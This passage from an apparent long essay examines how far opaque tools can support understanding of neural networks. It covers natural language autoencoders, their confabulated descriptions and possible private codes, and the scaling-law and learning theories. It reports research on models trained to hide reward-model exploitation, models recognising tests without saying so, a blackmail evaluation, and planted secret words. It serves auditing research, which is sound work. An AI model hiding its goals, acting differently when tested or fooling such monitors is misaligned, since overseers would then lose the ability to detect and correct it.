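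Emily Sullivan has argued that opacity matters less for understanding than many people think. She thinks the understanding we can get from a machine-learning model is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing in the world it is supposed to be about. A model that identifies skin cancer from photographs can help doctors understand the disease, because other research has connected the appearance of a patch of skin to cancer. A similarly opaque model that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces doesn't help anyone understand orientation, because there is little evidence about what connects facial appearance to orientation.

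Sullivan's argument is about using a model to understand something else. When researchers want to understand the model itself, they can't treat it as a black box, because its workings are what they are studying. But her point applies to their tools. If an opaque tool produces an explanation of a network, researchers need evidence that connects the explanation to that network.

These arguments suggest, as a working rule, that we may use an opaque tool's answer as evidence that a claim is true if we know how often the tool makes mistakes on cases with known answers. The answer alone doesn't justify claiming that we understand why the claim is true.

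The checks of the Riemann hypothesis fit the second half of this rule, since they established that the hypothesis is true, leaving others to explain why. But the first half is too narrow and should also allow a proof that a tool is reliable in place of an error rate. Some of the checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof, which is a stronger reason to trust them than a low error rate on past cases.

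Wu and colleagues' methods for estimating a random network's average output beat sampling on shallow networks but could do worse on deeper ones. An error rate measured on shallow networks therefore doesn't justify using them on deep ones.

The number of test cases also limits how low an error rate testing can establish. If a tool makes no mistakes in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. With 1,000 cases, that limit is 0.3%. This may be good enough for sorting documents, but it is far too high to support a claim that a model will cause a catastrophe less than once in a million uses.

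Some people might think the rule is too strict about understanding, because an unreadable explanation could still let an algorithm answer every question about what a network would do if something were different. The algorithm's user would then have the answers that Woodward requires an explanation to provide. But by de Regt and Dieks's criterion, the user still wouldn't understand the network, because they couldn't recognise any of the explanation's consequences without running the algorithm.

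The most serious objection is to the first half of the rule, and it follows from Winer's ban on trusting behaviour that nobody has seen. Relying on a tool's error rate means assuming that the tool will do as well on new cases as on old ones. This is reasonable if the new cases resemble the old ones and nothing has selected them to defeat the tool, but much less so if training has rewarded a model for looking safe, because the model may then differ from the test cases in a way that makes the tool fail.

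Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the tool on models that others have built to fool it. A good result would show that the tool can catch the deceptions those people thought of. If a model might hide its behaviour in a way nobody has thought of, the rule offers no support without a proof that covers such models. Nobody has such a proof for a large network.

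## Checking explanations written by AI models

Developers already audit their models with a second language model, itself opaque, that describes the first one's activations in words. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers used such descriptions during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. They found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own answer mentioned. The descriptions are easy to read, but many of their statements are false.

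### Labels for single neurons

Automatic descriptions began with single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues showed GPT-4 some texts with a neuron's activation on each word and asked it for a short label, such as "words of apology". GPT-4 then used only the label to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary of the same title. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automatic labelling to the features of sparse autoencoders.

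Even a high score shows only that the label predicts when the neuron is active, not that later layers use it. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons with the best scores. The neurons were active in 64% of the cases where their labels implied they would be, and the labels predicted only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. When the team intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels implied. Heap and colleagues found that even features of networks with random weights can get good scores.

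*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives a more recent example from GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. Fifteen sparse autoencoder features each responded strongly to one name, but the model still chose the right name on 98% of the prompts when Munigety ablated all fifteen. The features that responded most selectively tended to have the weakest effects.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

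Whereas a label describes one neuron across many texts, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation at one position in one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that description alone.

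If h is the activation, z the description and ĥ(z) the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the copy. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ(z)) / (average squared distance from h to the mean activation)

If activations have an average squared distance of 0.8 from their mean and 0.2 from their rebuilt versions, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. An FVE of 0 means the rebuilt activations are no more accurate than guessing the mean every time.

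Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the beginnings of many texts and writes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one stops. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a closer copy. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty stops the verbaliser from drifting too far from its original style. The FVE rises to 0.6–0.8.

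The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs ended in garbled text even as the FVE increased.

Researchers can instead train a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" The training requires examples with known answers, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles, simple rewordings of the questions shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%. When asked about a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, so if its description mentions Russian, the researcher didn't suggest it.

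### What the first tests found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their main case studies with other methods. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the second line began, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The team edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation. The model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

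A second experiment shows that such edits do more than make the edited words more likely. The prompt asked for an odd number but revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus almost always gave an even one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit added no numbers. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce the experiment with the public version of the model.

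In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the team suspected faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognises a test without mentioning it. They described the activations at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of transcripts met this criterion in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% for a standard coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations.

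Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so the team changed conditions that should affect whether it does. Steering the model towards representing its situation as a test raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. More realistic prompts gave equal or lower rates on all eleven evaluations, though some differences were within the noise.

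These rates are useful for comparisons, but they don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test. With 50 descriptions per transcript, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate per description would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss clear cases. In a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA detected this less often than reading the answers did.

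The auditing benchmark tested whether an AI agent could discover the hidden motive behind a model's odd behaviour. Researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools.

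The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the secret, so its information about the invented study may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. The answer would be useful to an auditor either way, but the result is weaker evidence that the descriptions report what the activations contain. The results also depended on the choice of layer, as an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

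### False statements in the descriptions

Researchers call fluent but false or unsupported details "confabulation". For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives figures of 64% for themes, 28% for named people and things, and 24% for details.

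When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim usually made the rebuilt activation less accurate than removing a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. They expected this difference to reduce confabulation during training, but the rate stayed roughly flat. All these results concern claims about the text. Nobody knows how often a description is wrong about the model's reasoning, so the team reads the descriptions for recurring themes and treats them as hypotheses to test by other methods.

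### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose a description makes two claims: that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first claim alone. If we replace the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only as far as the new words shift the rebuilt activation, regardless of which claim is true.

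In the extreme case, the two models develop a private code. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first records whether the text is angry or calm, and the second whether it is a question or a statement.

| Text | Activation | Description | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry question | (1, 1) | "A poem about snow" | (1, 1) |
| Angry statement | (1, −1) | "A recipe for soup" | (1, −1) |
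| Calm question | (−1, 1) | "A football report" | (−1, 1) |
| Calm statement | (−1, −1) | "A letter from a bank" | (−1, −1) |

The FVE is 1, the highest possible score, but every description is false. Someone who reads "a poem about snow" learns nothing about the text or what the model is doing with it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But this test would not detect the code in the table, which depends on meaning. A reconstructor that can process French could decode "un poème sur la neige" just as well as the English phrase.

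The experiments with edited descriptions are the best reply to Šekrst and Geld, because the edits changed the model's behaviour in the direction their meaning suggested. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation in the reward experiment influences the model's choice, but argue that it might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and that the edit would have the same effect in each case. They make a similar point about tests, where an activation that only registers artificial-looking prompts would also respond to steering and to more realistic wording. They acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treat reconstruction as proof. However, there may be no independent way to check descriptions of hidden goals and deception, which auditors most want to find.

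Zhang and Turner tested how much the truth of the descriptions depends on Claude's guesses in the first stage of training. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in the normal way, and another on guesses that Claude had made false on purpose. The second had an FVE of 0.68, close to the first one's 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims were wrong about the text. During reward training, the share of the normal NLA's claims that were right fell from 21% to 7.6%.

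Reward training removed some errors. When the team added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every guess, the verbaliser dropped it within 100 rounds, presumably because the sentence took up space without helping to identify anything. False statements that vary with the text can survive because they do help. The FVE may also have been high because even the false guesses usually quoted the last word correctly, which is the part of a description that matters most for rebuilding the activation. These NLAs were much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the figures may not apply to larger models.

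### Useful descriptions with more false details

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured usefulness and truth separately. One AI judge saw only the description and answered questions about the text or about what the model would do next. A second judge compared each claim with the text, and a third looked for unclear, contradictory or repetitive writing.

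To check that the descriptions contained more than the general topic, the team used pairs of sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how much more probability the first judge gave to the right answer when it read the matching description than when it read the description of the other sentence. This advantage grew during training, as did the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects. In three models, the FVE had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with a combined index of these two problems.

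Four NLAs that Anthropic had released showed the same combination. Using their descriptions, the judge answered 79–86% of questions about the text correctly, but the text did not support 76–93% of the claims in those descriptions. For a passage that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they show that the passage was about a real name, and the last two resemble the correct one.

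Lek and colleagues think the problem comes partly from the objective, because it rewards only the best single guess at the activation. Suppose the activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Without a description, a guess of "right" has a squared error of 0 if the activation points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, which averages 2. If a description narrows the options to left and right, the error is 0 or 4, which also averages 2, so the reward doesn't increase even though the description has eliminated half the possibilities.

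Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, a description that rules out up now helps. The table compares Flow-NLA with their own runs of the standard method.

| Model and training | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims the text doesn't support | Writing defects per description |
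|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B, standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B, standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA mostly prevents confabulation from growing during training but doesn't remove any confabulation present at the start, so most claims still lack support. Its descriptions were slightly worse for predicting the behaviour of Qwen and Apertus. The second judge compares claims only with the text, so it could mark a correct statement about the model's unwritten reasoning as unsupported.

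### Testing each claim separately

A description of a model's activation can get a high reconstruction score even if most of its claims contribute nothing. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested this by changing one claim at a time, as one might replace "set in Paris" with "set in Rome", and rebuilding the activation from the edited description. If the reconstruction hardly changed, the score was not evidence for that claim.

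Descriptions from the released Qwen NLA scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The general topic accounted for most of that score. Only 1.6–4.2% of 1,517 specific claims affected the reconstruction, depending on how large a drop Dingeto required to count an effect. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Probes suggested that many of the specific facts were absent from the activation, so the verbaliser could not have read them there.

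Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace descriptions, whose content was known exactly. Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. In one run, the reconstructor relied on the verbaliser's wording about a detail that came later in the text, which the activation could not yet contain. Dingeto then gave the verbaliser's descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never trained with it. For the details that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence. This test would expose the code in the table above.

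Dingeto addresses this problem by training the model under study so that simple probes can read chosen facts from its activations. An auditor can then check the verbaliser's claims about those facts with a fresh probe. In a small language model trained this way, such a probe still detected most false claims after an adversary had edited the descriptions to keep their reconstruction scores high. A probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and a model may store a fact without using it.

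### A procedure for checking a description

If an NLA describes a model as suspecting a safety test, an auditor can start by comparing the description's other claims with the transcript. An invented quotation or the wrong company name is a reason for caution, but accurate claims about the text don't show that the claim about suspicion is true. The check also becomes less informative if developers train the verbaliser to pass it. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a notice about Cornell's Korean courses, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities, while the one trained with the reward throughout mentioned only a "likely university setting". Rewarding true claims only in a short final phase improved accuracy with much less added vagueness.

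The auditor can then check whether the suspicion recurs at neighbouring positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. But a verbaliser with a systematic bias will repeat the same mistake, and some real information appears at only one position. In models that Bazzani and Mossing tested, a secret word showed up mostly at the start of the answer, while signs that a model had invented a fact appeared throughout the invented passage.

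The auditor next intervenes by changing "suspects a test" to "assumes a real user" in the explanation, rebuilding the activation from each version and steering the model with the difference. If the edit barely changes the rebuilt activation, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If steering changes the model's behaviour as expected, the activation probably matters, though it may represent something related, such as artificial wording. A failure to change behaviour is also hard to interpret. In the couplet experiment, replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where researchers had previously located the planning.

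The auditor also needs a baseline that sees only the transcript, because a good reader might have guessed the same thing without an NLA. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It usually did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a weak baseline can make an NLA look more informative than it is. They also cite a 2026 study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and several other tools added nothing to the transcript when predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Even if a strong reader works out from the transcript that a scenario is a test, the auditor still doesn't know whether the audited model did.

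Finally, the auditor can test the NLA on models with planted secrets, where the right answer is known. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used versions of four models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word, with 20 words for each model. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered version and had the NLA describe the difference. This revealed the word in most cases, even at positions before the user's message. They also tested models that were trained on harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and misbehaved more generally as a result. On these, the method beat a baseline without access to the activations but not the best existing techniques.

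A method that uncovers planted secrets may not uncover goals that a model develops in ordinary training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Failing to find a secret with an NLA is therefore weak evidence that none exists. In the auditing benchmark, where there was a secret to find, agents with an NLA missed it in at least 85% of attempts.

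## Judging general theories of how networks learn

Even a perfectly accurate description of a trained model wouldn't explain why training produced a model that works that way. Researchers know how the small transformer described earlier does clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms, but they would need a theory of learning to explain why training produced this method instead of a memorised table, and to predict how long that should take and whether a network twice as wide would end up with the same method.

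A theory of how networks learn makes predictions about training runs, so researchers have to test it by starting new runs with different widths, data or settings. Ablation and interchange interventions can't test it, because they examine a network after training. Researchers also have to make their predictions before the runs, because a run produces so many numbers that anyone who searches them afterwards will find a regularity somewhere, as Bennett's team did with the dead salmon.

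### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is emerging and propose to call it learning mechanics. In physics, forces move objects through space. In training, gradients move a network's weights, according to the rule

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient measures how much the loss, a measure of the network's error, would change if each weight changed slightly. The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. Learning mechanics would describe coarse quantities such as the average loss rather than individual weights, much as the theory of gases describes pressure without following each molecule. The goal would be accurate predictions of typical cases, whereas compact proofs give guarantees for the worst case.

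Simon and colleagues are optimistic partly because nothing about training is hidden. Researchers know the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule, and they can record every weight at every step. Training is still hard to explain because these simple ingredients interact in complicated ways. The paper gives five lines of evidence that the complications are manageable, each with a counterpart in physics.

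| Line of evidence | Example from neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases have exact solutions | Networks without nonlinear functions | The hydrogen atom |
| Very large systems become simpler | Networks with infinitely wide layers | The ideal gas law |
| Some coarse quantities obey simple laws | Loss falls steadily as computing power grows | Hooke's law |
| Researchers can separate the effects of training settings | Learning rates that carry over from small models to large ones | The number that predicts whether a flow will be turbulent |
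| Different systems behave alike | Image generators of different designs turn the same noise into nearly the same picture | Phase transitions in different materials |

The last line of the table is less certain than it looks. Vision models and language models seem to develop more similar internal representations as they improve, but the paper acknowledges recent work in which this convergence depended on how researchers measured similarity.

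Simon and colleagues also set seven criteria. The theory should be fundamental, starting from the rules of training and eventually explaining any assumptions it makes. It should be mathematical, predictive, intuitive and useful. It should be comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights in one picture, though not in every detail. And it should be humble, meaning explicit about where it breaks down. They expect it to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, which would include the two-unit network that computes absolute values.

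By these standards, mechanistic interpretability lacks compact mathematical principles and governing laws. Simon and colleagues describe it as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. They think this is natural, because it is hard to express a feature's meaning in an equation. They compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and hope that each will supply what the other lacks.

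No existing theory meets all seven criteria. A more practical test for a single theoretical result is whether it predicted a number in advance, whether it holds outside the simplified setting it came from, and whether anyone can state when it fails.

### Linear networks with exact solutions

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no ReLU or other nonlinear function between them. Its output is always a straight-line function of its input, so it can't compute an absolute value. Its training is still complicated, because the weights of different layers multiply each other.

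In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the training of such networks exactly for certain starting weights and inputs. Each pattern that links inputs to outputs in the data then develops independently. In a network with two layers of weights, let s be the strength of a pattern in the data and a its strength in the network so far. With time measured in suitable units, a changes at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

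Learning is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. Starting from a₀, the network is halfway there at time

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / 2s

Suppose the data contain one pattern of strength 4 and another of strength 1, and both start at 0.01 in the network. By time 0.75, the network has learned half of the strong pattern but only about 4% of the weak one. It reaches the halfway point on the weak pattern at time 2.30. Someone watching this run would see two separate stages, although the training rule never changed.

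This result predicts an entire learning curve in advance, and experiments on linear networks match it. In ordinary networks, only the qualitative pattern holds. They also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones, especially when they start from smaller weights, but the formula can't predict when a language model will learn to add. It explicitly assumes very small training steps, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and starting weights aligned with the task. It doesn't provide an estimate of the error when a real network violates these assumptions.

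### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers have to choose a learning rate before training, and a large model costs too much to train repeatedly with different ones. Under the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate for a narrow model is too high for a wide one. Greg Yang and colleagues dealt with this by writing the learning rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

The exponent c comes from theory, and η₀ comes from experiments on a small model. For example, if c is −1 for some layer and the best learning rate at a width of 256 is 0.01, then at a width of 4,096 it should be 0.01/16, or 0.000625.

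The exponent comes from analysing the limit of infinite width. Every scaling that neither stalls training nor makes it explode leads to one of two outcomes. In the "lazy" outcome, the hidden activations barely change, and the network fits the data through many tiny changes to its weights. In the "rich" one, the activations change and the network learns features. Yang and colleagues chose the exponents that give the rich outcome.

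Simon and colleagues reproduce a small experiment in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions used by the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has learned any features for interpretability researchers to find.

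Of the results considered here, learning-rate transfer has the strongest claim to predicting a useful number. In tests on transformers of different widths, the best base learning rate, η₀, stayed nearly constant. The method works well on real networks even though they are far from infinitely wide. The theory doesn't fully explain this success because it describes the infinite-width limit, while the practical benefit depends on how quickly the best η₀ stops changing as networks widen. Later studies suggest that a few statistics of the network stop changing at fairly small widths and largely determine the best η₀, but the evidence is mostly experimental.

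The failure condition is also vague, because transfer requires both models to be "sufficiently wide" and the theory doesn't specify a width. Many theorists hold a broader belief that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size would refute this belief if nobody could obtain the benefit in another way, but they admit that nobody has yet made the belief precise.

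### Stages of training in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, takes a Bayesian approach. Instead of following one network through training, it considers every possible setting of the weights and asks which settings the data favour. Many settings give the same outputs, as when someone doubles a unit's incoming weight and halves its outgoing one. Solutions with more of this freedom around them count as simpler. With n training examples, the data favour the solution with the lowest value of

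nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a complexity of 10, and a more accurate one has a loss of 0.49 and a complexity of 30. The simple solution wins until there are about 20,000 examples, and then the accurate one takes over.

Supporters of the theory think training passes through a series of similar switches. In 2023, they used the formula to predict stages in which a network's loss would stay roughly level while its complexity fell. They later observed one such stage in small language models and two in transformers trained on a simple statistical task, but only partly understood what was happening during these stages.

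This was a real prediction, but only of the kind of event, not its timing or size. To predict the timing, researchers would need to know the loss and complexity of each solution beforehand, but in practice they estimate complexity from networks they have already trained. It is also uncertain how well the theory applies to real training. The formula describes which solutions the data favour as the number of examples grows, whereas ordinary training follows a single path, one gradient step at a time. The observed stages suggest that the two are related, but the formula can't identify when training departs from what it describes. This makes it hard to treat a training run without the expected stages as evidence against the formula.

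### Scaling laws predict without explaining

A language model's loss usually measures how poorly it predicts the next token. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is also called log-perplexity. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss on them is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04.

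In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. For computing power C, the simplest form of the law is

L = A × C^(−α)

The constants A and α come from fitting the formula to earlier training runs. With invented values of A = 3 and α = 0.05, the formula gives these results.

| Computing power | Loss | Improvement on the previous row |
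|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | – |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 11%, so each reduction is smaller than the last. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. A developer who has done the training runs in the first three rows can predict the loss in the fourth before paying for that run.

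Scaling laws predict loss very well, and they hold for large commercial models as well as toy ones. But nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can reliably predict the exponent of a realistic network from its data and architecture.

One candidate explanation attributes the law to the structure of the task. Suppose a model learns separate skills, from most to least common in text, and the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^1.5. After the model has learned n skills, the loss from the remaining ones is roughly proportional to 1/√n, which is a power law. If researchers could measure the frequencies of skills independently, they could calculate the exponent before training any model. Other candidate explanations start from the geometry of the data or from superposition, and the architecture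 and training method may matter too.

A different empirical law shows what a derivation adds. The sharpness of a network is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. When researchers train a typical network on all its data at every step, the sharpness rises and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This value follows from the training rule. In a valley with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If η is 0.1 and h is 15, the factor is −0.5 and the network gets closer to the bottom with each step. If h is 25, the factor is −1.5 and it swings further out each time. The boundary is at 20, which is 2/0.1. Researchers can also explain why training doesn't diverge there, because the swings push the weights towards flatter regions. They can't yet explain why sharpness rises in realistic networks, but they can derive the value it hovers near,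 which nobody can do for a scaling exponent.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that the smooth loss curve also hides abrupt advances, which happen throughout training but disappear when researchers average everything into one number. A forecast of the loss is therefore a limited guide to a model's abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

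### Did OpenAI's models break the law?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Base models have been pretrained to predict text but haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the probability the models typically gave the right token grew by 2% a year before February 2026 and by 17% a year afterwards.

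This seems to contradict the scaling laws. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the formula implies that the yearly improvement shrinks. To make the loss fall seven times as fast with the same constants, a company that had been tripling its computing power each year would have to multiply it by about 3⁷, or more than 2,000, a year.

But the laws relate loss to computing power, data and model size within one family of models, while METR's graph relates loss to the date, so several things the laws hold fixed may have changed. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it already had. This fits the figures Mowshowitz describes, in which GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three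 years earlier. If gw is right, the slow period was the anomaly and the later models were partly catching up.

A new training method could also change the constants. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If the gain grew steadily in between, an exponent of 0.05 would become about 0.056. Changes in the training data matter too, since a model that trains on more code should predict code better.

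Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord is concerned the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, and notes that it changed how it divides text into tokens, which can make losses hard to compare. But that change came with GPT-4o, long before the bend in the curve.

The acceleration doesn't refute the scaling laws, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the laws' conditions held. It does show that the laws can predict little about progress over time, which depends on when people change the method. But someone who blames every surprise on a new method makes the laws impossible to refute. A fair test would hold the new method and data fixed, train models of several sizes, and check whether a power law fits their losses and predicts the loss of the next size up. As a first step, Raschka asks for the same graph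 with computing power in place of dates.

The answer matters in practice because Pachocki proposes using perplexity to set shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but points out that it leaves out later reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates the size of this gap for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same base perplexity, scores on a general index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, so a limit on loss would not work as a limit on ability.

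### Is a general theory necessary, or even possible?

Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in everyday practice and that developers found most training methods by trial and error, so a sceptic can say that developers have managed without it. Simon and colleagues reply that engineers built steam engines before anyone had thermodynamics, which went on to explain far more than engines. Theory already saves developers some expensive trials through learning-rate transfer. Trial and error is also a poor way to learn about rare or irreversible failures, although a theory of typical behaviour would not rule those out either.

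The more serious doubt is whether a theory is possible. A large model has hundreds of billions of interacting weights, and what it learns depends on its data. Nobody has a simple description of everything people write, so a full theory of language models might need a theory of nearly everything people write about. Training methods also change so quickly that a theory of this year's models could be obsolete next year.

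Simon and colleagues answer that physicists explain gases without tracking molecules, and that very different kinds of data share statistical regularities. For example, word frequencies follow the same kind of power law in many languages. The similarities between networks of different designs suggest that researchers would not need a new theory for every new method. These replies make it plausible that there is a general theory of some coarse quantities, and part of one already exists for a few, such as the best learning rate.

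General theories of learning are less persuasive about the quantities that matter most to model auditors. Simon and colleagues accept that most coarse statistics don't seem to obey a simple law, and that learning mechanics would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. Whether a model is deceiving its developers is one such question. An auditor might find out from a general theory which internal structures training tends to produce, but would still have to examine the particular model.

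## Testing whether an explanation helps people predict, audit and decide

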